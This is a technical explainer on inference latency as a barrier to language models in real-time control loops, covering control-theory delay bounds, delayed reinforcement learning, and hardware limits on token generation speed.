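# Inference latency as a barrier to real-time control by language models

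## Control loops, deadlines and the time a language model takes

Inference latency is the time a trained AI model takes to turn an input into an answer. A language model, which reads text (and often images) and writes text in reply, takes from a few tenths of a second to several minutes, depending on the model, the chips it runs on and how much text it generates to reach an answer. This delay is acceptable when someone wants a contract summarized. It becomes a problem when the model has to control something that keeps changing before it can answer, such as a car, a drone under attack or a position in a falling market.

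Engineers call that kind of work a control loop, which is a repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting in which each action changes the next observation. For example, a driver following a lorry on a motorway sees the gap shrink and eases off the accelerator, then sees it widen and corrects again. No single observation has to be perfect, because another follows a moment later. But each correction only helps if it suits the gap at the moment the driver makes it. A driver who acted on the road as it looked three seconds ago would brake too late and accelerate into gaps that had already closed.

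### How a correct action fails

Each pass through a loop has a deadline, the latest moment at which an action is still useful. Two measures of delay bear on whether the action makes it. Latency is the time from sending the model an observation to receiving its complete answer. Action age is the time from the observation to the moment the resulting action takes effect. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, recorded both while models played video games that kept running during each decision. If the observation falls at time t_o, the response at t_r and the action at t_a, then

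latency = t_r − t_o

action age = t_a − t_o

The two differ whenever an answer has to wait before it can take effect, for instance until the next tick of the game clock. Of the two, action age determines the outcome, because the action is applied to the world as it is at t_a, which may have changed since the model observed it at t_o.

One recorded failure in the game Snake shows how a delay can make a safe move unsafe. The snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds. The model chose to turn left, which was safe from the snake's position at the time, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake had moved one square further down, so turning left led it into a fatal decoy. The turn would have worked if the game had paused for the answer.

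Systems differ in what happens while the model is still working on its answer. In the games of Pan and colleagues, the last command stays in force, so a running Mario keeps running towards the enemy. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), the environment advances at a fixed interval and counts the step as no action if the model has not finished. Both rules have counterparts outside games. A car whose controller is late keeps its last steering angle, while a trading program that is late has not yet placed its order.

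A tight deadline can also remove most of the benefit of reasoning before answering. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested a model on 600 accept-or-reject decisions in two modes, a fast mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons first. The median answer took 0.88 seconds in fast mode and 2.06 seconds in thinking mode. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 98.8% of the fast answers and 54.5% of the thinking answers arrived in time. Thinking mode beat fast mode by 0.123 on the study's measure of realized value when the deadline was a minute, but by only 0.005 when it was 2.1 seconds.

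Those figures measure latency from when the request is sent, and a quoted latency is hard to interpret without knowing that starting point. In a laboratory, timing starts earlier, when the measurement becomes available. Measured that way, the time spent preparing the requests and spacing them out was enough to make at least 96.5% of answers miss the 2.1-second deadline in either mode.

A control loop must also be judged by its slowest responses, not just its typical ones, because it repeats and will sooner or later encounter them. Engineers track these delays as tail latency, such as the delay of the slowest one in a hundred answers. In the Mario tests of Pan and colleagues, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its developer Xiaomi promotes for quick replies, had a median latency of 0.88 seconds, but one answer in twenty took 13.64 seconds or more. If a controller meets its deadline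 95% of the time and its delays are independent of one another, it has only about a 36% chance of making twenty decisions in a row without a late one.

### Where the time goes

Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words: a short common word is often a single token, a long or rare one several. They handle the two directions quite differently. A model can process the tokens of its input in parallel, but it has to write its output one token at a time, since each new token depends on those before it. For a model that a user reaches over a network, the delay from observation to effect is then roughly

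action age = network + queue + reading the input + (output tokens ÷ output speed) + applying the action

The network term covers the trip to the data centre and back, and the queue term covers the wait for hardware shared with other users. Together with reading the input, these make up nearly all of the time to first token, which is the wait before the model starts to produce output. The fourth term is the time the model takes to write its output, where output speed means tokens per second for one user. The last term covers the time between the finished answer and its effect, during which a program has to interpret the text and then a brake has to close or an order has to reach the exchange.

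A language model reads a short input quickly but takes much longer to read a very long one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, switched reasoning off, asked several models to reply with the single word "OK" and timed the first token. By its fitted curve, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol needed 2.34 seconds on an input of about 50,000 tokens and 15.14 seconds on one of about 850,000. A simple controller's input is far shorter, since a speed reading and a distance would fill a few dozen tokens, but an agent that includes its whole history in each input moves towards that range as the history grows. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the scatter in its timings came from queueing and routing. If so, part of the delay in the slowest responses comes from outside the model, and a better model would not reduce it.

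Published figures for "output speed" may not match the formula above, which uses the rate once writing has begun. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that times commercial models around the clock, has since November 2026 divided output tokens by the full duration of the request, including the wait for the first token, so using its figures in the formula counts that wait twice.

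For many current models, the largest part of the delay comes from reasoning tokens, which are text the model writes to work out an answer before giving it. The user may never read this text, but each token of it takes as long to write as a token of the answer. This is why Artificial Analysis lists a separate time to first *answer* token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lets the user choose how much effort the model spends, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives this time as 3.07 seconds at the lowest setting, 5.91 at medium, 36.70 at high and 200.35 at the maximum. Output speed stayed between 45 and 49 tokens per second across the settings, so the extra three minutes are almost entirely spent writing about 9,000 more tokens. With the extra reasoning, the model's score on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability rose from 43 to 57.

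Suppose a language model controls a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The model takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 100 tokens per second. Not counting the time to apply the command, a 300-token reply containing a short paragraph of reasoning and a command takes 0.5 + 300 ÷ 100 = 3.5 seconds. The car travels 105 metres in that time.

At an output speed of 3,400 tokens per second, writing time falls to 0.09 seconds, total reply time to about 0.59 seconds, and the distance to 17.6 metres. NVIDIA reports about this speed for a mid-sized model on its Groq 3 LPX hardware, though Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that the test system was serving one request at a time.

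| Reply | First-token wait | Writing | Total | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens at 100 tokens/s | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s | 105 m |
| 300 tokens at 3,400 tokens/s | 0.5 s | 0.09 s | 0.59 s | 17.6 m |
| 10 tokens at 100 tokens/s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.6 s | 18 m |

In the second row, the wait for the first token makes up 85% of the delay. The car would travel 15 metres during that wait even if the model then wrote its output instantly, so any further gain from a faster chip must come from reading the input faster. In the third row, ordinary hardware achieves almost the same result because the model writes less, but this means giving up its reasoning, which may or may not have been useful.

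Half a second is optimistic for the strongest models. Artificial Analysis measured 2.27 seconds to the first answer token for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort, the fastest of its five settings. The car travels 68 metres in that time, and six kilometres in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to start answering at maximum effort.

### The claim in three parts

It is tempting to conclude that language models stay out of fast control loops because they are slow, and that they will enter them once they are quick. This runs together three statements, each of which could hold without the others:

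- (a) Latency is what now excludes language models from fast loops.
- (b) Ordinary benchmarks hide this, because they wait for the model.
- (c) The barrier can be removed soon.

Part (a) is about causes, and it is easy to get wrong because answering too late and answering in time but badly look alike from outside. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that judgments must be timely as well as logical. If latency is the cause, giving the same model more time on the same task should fix the failure. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a set of live tasks for agents that work from images, stopping the clock during each decision raised the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from 6.0% to 29.8%. This large effect supports (a), but the model still failed about seven in ten tasks with the clock stopped.

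Part (b) depends on whether the evaluation is paused or live. In a paused test the environment stops while the model decides, and in a live one it keeps running. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support and coding pause. Pan and colleagues compared fourteen earlier benchmarks and found that in nine of them the environment stays still during the model's turn. Pausing is reasonable because it isolates the quality of the decision, while a live score depends partly on how fast the provider's servers were that week. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) attempts a compromise with a "token clock", which advances the environment by a fixed amount for every token the model writes. This makes the score independent of server speed, but it counts only the writing term of the formula and leaves out the network and the queue.

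Part (c) is a forecast, and "soon" has no meaning in it unless the control loop is specified. A system that replies in half a second is fast enough for a task with a two-second deadline, but it takes 50 times too long for one with a ten-millisecond deadline.

All three parts concern language models, not computers or AI in general. Small specialised programs have run in fast loops for decades. A car's anti-lock brake controller adjusts the pressure many times a second, and trading programs place and cancel orders in well under a thousandth of a second. Each of these programs reads a few numbers and does one job. A language model can take an instruction in ordinary words and cope with a situation that nobody wrote a rule for, but whether it can do this at the speed of a fast loop is an open question.

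Besides using faster chips, engineers can cut the delay in four main ways, which act on different terms of the formula. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that each token takes less computation to read or write. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the model runs faster and needs less memory, though Artificial Analysis cautions that this can also affect the quality of the output.

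A decision model, also called a System-1 model, scores predefined options in one pass and writes no text, which removes nearly all of the writing time. *System1-Arena* gives an example in which Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, rated a software vulnerability by answering nine set questions. When asked how an attacker would reach the flaw, Jev gave "network" a probability of 1.00. For severity, it gave level 4 a probability of 0.76 and level 3 a probability of 0.19. In the live games of Pan and colleagues, Jev took 0.52 seconds on average to answer, compared with about 19 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort. However, a person or another program has to list the options beforehand, and the model cannot choose anything that is not on the list.

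On-board computing, or edge deployment, means running the model inside the vehicle, robot or weapon rather than in a remote data centre. This removes the network delay and, because the machine has no other users, the wait in a queue. But a vehicle can carry and power far less hardware than a data centre, so the same model will process input and generate output more slowly on board, if it fits in memory at all.

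## What theory says about how much delay a loop can bear

Delay can make a control loop overshoot, as happens in a shower with a long pipe. The water is cold, so the bather turns up the heat, feels no change and turns it up again, and a few seconds later the water is scalding. Turning it down overshoots in the same way, because the bather is reacting to water that left the mixer seconds ago. A bather who makes a small change and waits avoids the problem. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, gives the delay at which a loop starts to fail like this, and how much longer the delay can be if the controller makes smaller corrections.

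### When a correction arrives half a cycle late

Suppose a controller pushes against an error that swings back and forth at a frequency of ω radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians, so at 2 rad/s one cycle takes about three seconds. A push that arrives τ seconds late lags the swing by ωτ radians. If the lag reaches half a cycle, the error has already changed direction by the time the push arrives, so the push makes the swing bigger.

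The physical system uses up part of that half cycle itself, since heavy things respond slowly. Engineers call what is left the phase margin, φ. They read it off at the crossover frequency, where a disturbance that travels once round the loop comes back at its original size. The controller corrects slower errors strongly and faster ones hardly at all, so the crossover frequency is a rough measure of how fast the loop can react. The loop stays stable only if the delay takes up less than the margin:

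ωτ < φ, or τ < φ/ω

Here τ is the whole action age, including the time to sense and to act. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) relies on the fact that in learning systems, too, delays in observing, deciding and acting add up, and only the total matters for the decision.

The usual rule of thumb is a phase margin of 45 to 60 degrees, according to Mirkin in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*. A loop with a 45° margin (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 2 rad/s can tolerate 0.785 ÷ 2 = 0.39 seconds of added delay, while one with a crossover frequency of 20 rad/s can tolerate 39 milliseconds. At exactly these delays the loop oscillates indefinitely, so the added delay in a usable loop must be well below them.

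The formula also gives the fastest loop that a model with a known delay could close. With a 45° margin, one cycle at the crossover frequency has to last more than eight times the delay. Claude Fable 5.1 needed 2.27 seconds to start its answer at its fastest setting, which limits it to cycles of about 18 seconds or longer. GPT-6 Astra at high effort needed 36.7 seconds, which limits it to cycles of nearly five minutes or longer.

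A stronger controller tolerates less delay. In a worked exercise in the course notes *Delay and delay margin*, raising the controller's gain tenfold cuts the tolerable delay from 3.49 to 0.296 seconds. The phase margin falls only from about 100° to 85°, but the crossover frequency rises tenfold. Mirkin compares two loops with the same phase margin of 135°, one of which tolerates 23.6 seconds of delay and the other 0.236 seconds.

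The formula holds if the system is linear and stable to begin with, has a single crossover frequency, and responds only weakly to very fast signals. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, gives an example with three crossover frequencies. Applying the formula at the one with the smallest phase margin gives a maximum delay of 121 seconds, but the true limit is 0.43 seconds.

### Errors that grow by themselves

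The problems described so far all come from the controller's late corrections. Some systems are unstable on their own. A balanced stick, for example, falls faster the further it leans. In the simplest such system, an uncorrected error grows as e^(pt), where p is the growth rate, so it doubles every 0.69/p seconds.

Under proportional control, which pushes back in proportion to the error, this system can be stable only if τ < 1/p, which is about 1.4 times the doubling time. If the error doubles every second, the delay must be less than 1.44 seconds. That limit is for a controller that pushes only just hard enough to stop the growth. By the formula in Mirkin's notes, a controller twice as strong has to act within 0.87 seconds.

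A controller that also responds to how quickly the error is changing can tolerate a delay close to 2/p, or 2.9 seconds in this example. Mirkin proves that no fixed linear controller can do better if it has to work at every delay from zero up to the limit. A controller designed for one known delay can exceed 2/p, but it has to act on a forecast, and any measurement error grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

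*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that with any linear controller, the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least e^(pτ), where p is the growth rate of an uncorrected error and τ is the delay. This minimum doubles each time the delay grows by the time an uncorrected error takes to double. Assuming a human delay of about 0.3 seconds, the paper's model gives a one-metre stick balanced on the palm a growth rate of roughly 3.8 per second and a minimum amplification of about 3. For a 25-centimetre stick the minimum is about 10, which fits the everyday experience that short sticks are harder to balance. With a delay of 2.27 seconds, the minimum for the one-metre stick would be about 6,000, which is too high for any sensor to be accurate enough.

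If an uncorrected error neither grows exponentially nor keeps oscillating, there is no such limit on the delay. Mirkin shows that a controller can then be designed to tolerate any delay, though tolerating longer delays means responding more slowly. He adds that delay tolerance makes little engineering sense as the only goal. A slow language model could therefore regulate the temperature of a large building, as long as slow corrections are acceptable.

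### Frequent commands and late ones

A loop's update rate, or how often it issues a command, is easily confused with its delay. If a model needs three seconds per answer and starts on the next observation as soon as it finishes the last, it issues a command every three seconds. But just before each new command arrives, the current one is based on an observation that is six seconds old.

Suppose thirty copies of the model run in parallel, starting a tenth of a second apart. Together they issue ten commands a second, and the observation behind the current command is never more than 3.1 seconds old. This helps, but adding more copies cannot bring that age below three seconds, because each copy still takes three seconds to run. The system would appear to react ten times a second but would take three seconds to respond to a child running into the road.

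Variable delays cause a further problem when errors grow, because the harm rises much faster than the delay. With the delays of MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed in the Mario tests, an uncorrected error that doubles every second would grow 1.8-fold during the median wait and more than 12,000-fold during one wait in twenty. The average latency is a fair guide when each late answer does little harm and the loop recovers, but a bad one when a single late answer causes a crash.

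For this reason, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a way to choose AI models for robots, compares the deadline with the 95th percentile of the full delay, from capturing the newest camera frame to delivering the plan. Timing the model alone on an idle chip can show that a candidate is too slow, but not that it is fast enough. A model that only just passes the 95th-percentile test could still be late on 5% of its decisions, which is three times a minute at one decision a second.

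### Delay as a problem of decisions

The bounds above apply to tasks where the goal is to keep an error small. Many tasks that people might give a language model, such as playing a game or managing a portfolio, are better described as a series of choices that earn rewards. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually models these tasks as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The standard version assumes that the state does not change while the agent chooses an action.

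Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the world waits while the agent chooses, and give the agent exactly one time step to pick an action. They prove that this setup is equivalent to an ordinary decision process with a one-step delay, provided the state also includes the action already under way. Existing theory therefore still applies, but the problem is harder to learn. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, did worse in the real-time version of the same simulated tasks. A model that needs twenty steps to answer would have to be split into stages of at most one step each before the proof applied to it directly.

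Longer delays are the subject of Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, who assume that each action takes effect a fixed number of steps, m, after the agent chooses it. Their simplest example has two states, and at each step the world switches to the other state with probability p. The agent earns one point whenever its action matches the state at the moment the action takes effect. The best fixed rule is to act for the state that will most probably hold by then, and it earns on average

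(1 + (2p − 1)^m) ÷ 2

points per step. If p is 1, the agent can count the switches and delay costs nothing. If p is 0.5, any delay reduces it to guessing.

| Delay in steps | Average reward, p = 0.99 | Average reward, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The loss in performance from a delay thus depends on how predictable the world is over that time. Better reasoning cannot raise these figures, because the agent in the example already makes the best possible use of what it has seen.

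An agent can in principle keep track of everything relevant by adding all its pending actions to the state. With four possible actions and a delay of ten steps, that multiplies the number of states by about a million. Derman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds a standard planning method then needs grows exponentially with the delay. They also prove that the agent can do without the enlarged state, since a rule based only on the latest observed state can be just as good, as long as the rule may change from step to step.

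Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, treat delay as something the designer chooses by picking a larger or smaller model. They split the agent's regret, the reward it misses compared with a perfect player, into three parts, which come from learning, from inaction (when no answer is ready and a default behaviour takes over) and from delay. In the worst case, a single copy of a slow model keeps losing reward through inaction forever, however much it learns. Running enough staggered copies removes the loss from inaction, and the number needed grows in proportion to the time per answer.

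The loss from delay remains, and its worst-case lower bound grows with 1 − qⁿ. Here n is the number of steps that pass while the model computes, and q is the probability of the most likely next state in the situation where the next state is hardest to predict. At 60 steps a second, if the model takes one second to answer, 1 − qⁿ is 0.06 for q = 0.999 and 0.45 for q = 0.99. These values show how quickly the loss can grow, but they do not predict any particular score.

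In experiments with games that kept running while the network computed, running several copies at staggered times let networks of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) play Tetris well. With only one copy, networks of a million parameters or more did no better than random play. The benefit in other games varied. The delayed agents beat human scores in Krull, which is predictable, but struggled to stay at human level in Boxing, where the opponent moves very randomly. Riemer and colleagues gave every copy its own processor core, so the result depends on plentiful hardware. The networks were also trained on each game and were far smaller than today's language models.

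### Acting on a forecast

If an answer will take effect two seconds from now, a controller can choose it for the world as it will be in two seconds. In 1957, Otto Smith proposed a formal way to do this, using a controller that contains a model of the process it controls. Mirkin explains that the Smith predictor responds to the model's estimate of the output without the delay, instead of the delayed measurement. If the model is exact and the delay is known, engineers can design the controller as though there were no delay, and the response just comes later. Mirkin also shows that every controller that stabilises a linear system with a fixed delay can be rewritten as a predictor of this general kind.

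Prediction works for learning agents too. Derman and colleagues' algorithm starts from the last observed state, applies a learned model of the world once for each pending action, and then chooses an action for the predicted state. It beat two alternatives in 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps. When the task was to balance a pole whose mass changed randomly, an agent that ignored the delay failed badly at five steps, while the predicting agent still did well at 25. In the Atari games, however, the agent used the game simulator itself to predict, and no comparable simulator exists for a city street.

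A controller that predicts ahead to offset a delay has to be set for the length of that delay. In an example by Mirkin, the engineer makes such a controller steadily more aggressive. At one point, a tiny increase in aggressiveness cuts the extra delay it can tolerate from 1.4 to 0.67 times the nominal delay. At the extreme it can tolerate no extra delay, although the phase margin is still 60°. This is a problem for a language model, because its delay depends on how much it writes. Fixing the length of the answer or holding every answer until a set time would make the delay predictable, but holding answers would delay each one as long as the slowest one allowed.

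Randomness is a harder obstacle because forecast errors build up with each step. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) trained one algorithm at a range of delays, with and without random disturbances to its actions. Without the disturbances, performance dropped initially but declined little as the delay grew further, whereas with them it fell more noticeably. A single forecast can also be wrong in a way that its average error doesn't show. Derman and colleagues describe an object that starts in the middle and, once it drifts to one side, tends to keep going that way. After a long delay, it is almost certainly far to the left or far to the right, but its expected position is still the middle. An agent that relies on the expected position therefore prepares for a place where the object will rarely be.

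An opponent can be unpredictable on purpose. In *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, Ferguson analyses a ship that moves one step left or right each turn while a bomber watches from overhead. The bomber has one bomb, which takes two turns to fall, and can wait as long as it likes before dropping it. If the ship repeats its last move with probability 0.618 and reverses with probability 0.382, the bomber cannot hit it more than 38.2% of the time, even if it knows the ship's strategy. With no lag the bomber would always hit, and with a lag of one turn it would hit half the time. For a lag of three turns, Ferguson puts the hit rate between 28.4% and 29.4% if both play optimally.

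Being cleverer would not help the bomber in this game; only a faster bomb would. The game overstates how well a ship can evade, because a real ship has momentum and cannot reverse at will. Forecasts of a real opponent are most accurate over the time it physically needs to change course, and they get worse quickly after that.

### Whether the language model has to be in the fast loop

All these results assume a loop whose speed, growth rate and degree of randomness are already specified. They show how much delay that loop can bear, but not whether the language model has to close it.

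Engineers often avoid putting a language model inside the real-time loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, analyses a model's latency as an ordinary delay and a failed request as a lost signal, but keeps the model strictly above the loop, where it adjusts the settings of a faster controller. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) explains why. A model's size affects both its capability and its speed, and a control system that waits for the model can never react faster than the model does. In that paper's design, the model produces one configuration per request, and a fast conventional program makes every routine decision.

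The model's deadline depends on how control is divided between the model and any faster controller. According to *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, if the machine repeats its last command whenever the model is late, the model has to answer within one control period, and errors grow unchecked until it does. If a fast controller follows the model's last plan using fresh measurements, the model only has to answer before the plan needs replacing. Until then, the fast controller can keep errors bounded, provided it tends to shrink them.

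Whether a task can be divided between a fast controller and a slower language model depends on how often situations arise that the controller cannot handle and that need a response before the model can give one. Keeping a drone level in a gust takes no understanding of language, and a small program does it well. Working out that a person waving in the road is directing traffic around an accident may take the kind of understanding a language model has, and the car may have two seconds or twenty to do it. Stability bounds and regret formulas don't include the frequency of such situations, so it has to come from tests and from records of real driving, fighting and trading.

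## How fast chips can run a model, in data centres and on board

When a chip writes text for a single user, it spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory and comparatively little on arithmetic. The weights are the billions of values that make up a trained model. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that each new token requires a full pass over every weight. Because a model writes its tokens one after another, the chip has to fetch the same weights again for each token.

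This limits the output speed for one user:

output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion weights, which take up 31 gigabytes at one byte (8 bits) each. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, a recent generation of the graphics processors that run most AI, fetch about 8 terabytes a second. If it fetches every weight for each token, one of these GPUs can generate at most about 258 tokens per second (8,000 ÷ 31). Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's on-board computer for robots, fetches 273 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 9 tokens per second (273 ÷ 31).

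A smaller model with fewer bits per weight raises the limit in proportion. Two billion weights at 4 bits each take up one gigabyte, so a model of that size could write up to 273 tokens per second on Jetson Thor. The table shows the minimum time to write a 20-token command and 1,700 tokens of reasoning. Gemma 4 31B writes about 1,700 tokens before it answers, judging by the timings in Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, a comparison of the companies that sell access to the model.

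| Model | Memory bandwidth | Speed limit | 20-token command | 1,700 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion weights, 8 bits | 8 TB/s (data centre) | 258 tokens/s | 0.08 s | 6.6 s |
| 31 billion weights, 8 bits | 273 GB/s (on board) | 9 tokens/s | 2.3 s | 193 s |
| 2 billion weights, 4 bits | 273 GB/s (on board) | 273 tokens/s | 0.07 s | 6.2 s |

The small model could generate text as fast on board as the large one does in the data centre. The large model, if run on board, would need more than two seconds to produce even a short command, and over three minutes if it reasoned first.

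Actual speeds are lower because no chip sustains its full bandwidth, and because for each token the model also reads a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far. This cache grows with the agent's history.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises their maximum speed but does not reduce the memory they need. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of AI hardware from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At 8 bits per weight, a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second would allow at most 163 tokens per second. But the hardware has to hold all 1.6 terabytes of weights, because the next token may use any of them, and Jetson Thor has only 128 gigabytes of memory.

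The memory limit applies mainly to writing output. When a model reads its input, it uses each weight it fetches for all the input tokens at once, so reading is much faster. In *Gemma 4 Models* (2026), a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user timed a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B on one machine. The model read a 2,048-token input at about 1,770 tokens per second and wrote output at 6.8, about 260 times slower.

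This is why decision models, which score options without generating text, can be much quicker. On the forum user's machine, the first response to a 512-token input came after 0.38 seconds. But a decision model still has to read its weights at least once. Reading 31 gigabytes takes 4 milliseconds at data-centre bandwidth and 114 milliseconds on Jetson Thor, so a decision model of that size could not run on board in a loop with a ten-millisecond deadline.

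### Ways past the memory limit

The most direct remedy is faster memory. Groq 3 LPX, the NVIDIA hardware behind the 3,400 tokens per second in the car example, keeps the weights in memory on the processor chip. According to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), each chip reads this memory at about 150 terabytes a second but has only 500 megabytes. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, has 288 gigabytes of slower memory.

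A 31-gigabyte model therefore needs at least 62 Groq chips, each holding part of it. The chips read in parallel, and each can read its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds, which raises the memory limit to about 300,000 tokens per second. The measured speed is only about one-ninetieth of that, or about 290 microseconds per token, so memory bandwidth is no longer what limits the system.

Much of the remaining time probably goes on communication, because chips that share a model have to combine their partial results many times for each token. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the time for one transfer as

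transfer time = A + N ÷ B

where A is a fixed delay before the first bit arrives, N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the link. With a single user, N is tiny. A set of 5,000 intermediate values takes up about ten kilobytes, which the 96 links on a Groq chip could together carry in under a hundredth of a microsecond. A wider link would save almost nothing, so the fixed delay decides the speed.

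Suppose a model has 60 layers and its chips exchange results twice per layer. If each exchange has a fixed delay of 2 microseconds, communication takes 240 microseconds per token and the model cannot exceed about 4,200 tokens per second, however many chips share the work. With a delay of 10 microseconds, the limit is about 830 tokens per second.

Groq's designers reduce the fixed delay by planning every transfer in advance. According to Peddie, the compiler, the program that prepares the model for the hardware, assigns each transfer to a particular clock cycle, so the chips do not have to coordinate their use of the links while they run. A chip also sends each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as that piece is ready. The fixed schedule should make computing time more predictable, which is useful in a control loop, but it does not affect delays in the network or the queue.

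Cerebras, a rival chip company, avoids many transfers between chips by making each processor from an entire wafer of silicon, which other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. Its CS-4 system combines three wafers. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) gives the system's total memory bandwidth as 129.6 petabytes a second, about 16,000 times that of a Blackwell GPU, and the delay between wafers as two microseconds.

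Speculative decoding works on any of these chips and gets several tokens out of each pass over the weights. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes little longer than writing one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and replaces that token with its own. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the text has the same quality as if the large model had written it alone. If the small model drafts k tokens and each has an independent probability a of passing the check, the average number of tokens per pass is

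(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens and a = 0.8, this comes to 3.4. On Jetson Thor, with the 2-billion-weight model as the drafter, drafting would take at least 15 milliseconds and checking 114. That raises the limit for the 31-billion-weight model from 9 tokens per second to 26.

If a drops to 0.4, the limit is only 13. Small models predict routine text more accurately than unusual text, so a controller that relies on speculative decoding may slow down when something unusual happens. An engineer who tested it only on routine driving would overestimate its speed in an emergency.

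Diffusion language models, which Google and the start-up Inception have both built, start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise the whole block in each pass until the text is finished. A model that finishes 100 tokens in ten passes reads its weights ten times, rather than the 100 times needed to write one token at a time. For the 31-billion-weight model on Jetson Thor, this would cut the minimum time for 100 tokens from 11.4 seconds to 1.1.

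Using fewer passes tends to make a diffusion model's text worse, because tokens chosen in the same pass cannot depend on one another. Diffusion also helps least with the short replies that a controller needs most often, since writing a five-token command one token at a time takes only five passes.

A manufacturer can go further and build the weights into the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them. The start-up Taalas has done this for a small version of Meta's open model Llama. Such a chip can run only the model it was made for, so changing the model means manufacturing a new chip. This is a serious drawback in a data centre, where operators change models every few months, but it may matter less in a vehicle part that does the same job for years. The circuit also grows with the number of weights, so the method suits small models best.

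### Measured speeds

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX entered full production in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as its first customer (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). According to NVIDIA, its median output speed was 3,431 tokens per second when Artificial Analysis tested it on Gemma 4 31B with an input of 100,000 tokens. Peddie gives 3,382 for an input of 10,000 tokens, so input length made almost no difference to output speed.

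In NVIDIA's own tests on coding tasks, the median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks exceeded 5,500. NVIDIA offers speculative decoding as one way to run the system, and this may explain why the speed depends on the task, since code is easier to guess than most text.

NVIDIA (2026) published results for ordinary GPUs from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark that uses coding and office tasks. The results are for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot.

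| Model | Hardware | Input tokens | Tokens per second for one user | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 100,000 | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cerebras | 100,000 | 882 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B | SambaNova | 10,000 | 488 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | – | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| Kimi K3 | 48 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs | about 30,000 at first, growing | 56 | NVIDIA |

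The CS-4 figure does not show that Cerebras has overtaken Groq, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, despite its name, uses only about 5 billion weights per token, a sixth as many as Gemma 4 31B. The Kimi K3 figure covers the whole request, including the wait for the first token, and the GPUs were serving 48 requests at once.

Generation speed greatly affects how long a reasoning model takes to answer. At 3,431 tokens per second, the 1,700 tokens that Gemma 4 31B writes before answering take half a second. Through Google's own service, the first token of the answer arrives after 34.73 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B*. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres during the first wait and more than a kilometre during the second.

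The half second does not include reading the input, and a provider that generates tokens quickly can still be slow to start its answer. In tests by Artificial Analysis, SambaNova, which designs its own AI chips, generated 488 tokens per second, while Modular, which serves a 4-bit version of Gemma, generated 290. Yet SambaNova's answer began after 6.82 seconds and Modular's after 6.41. If both generated about 1,700 tokens of reasoning first, SambaNova spent about 3.5 seconds generating them and more than three seconds on the network, the queue and reading the input, while Modular spent less than one second on those other steps.

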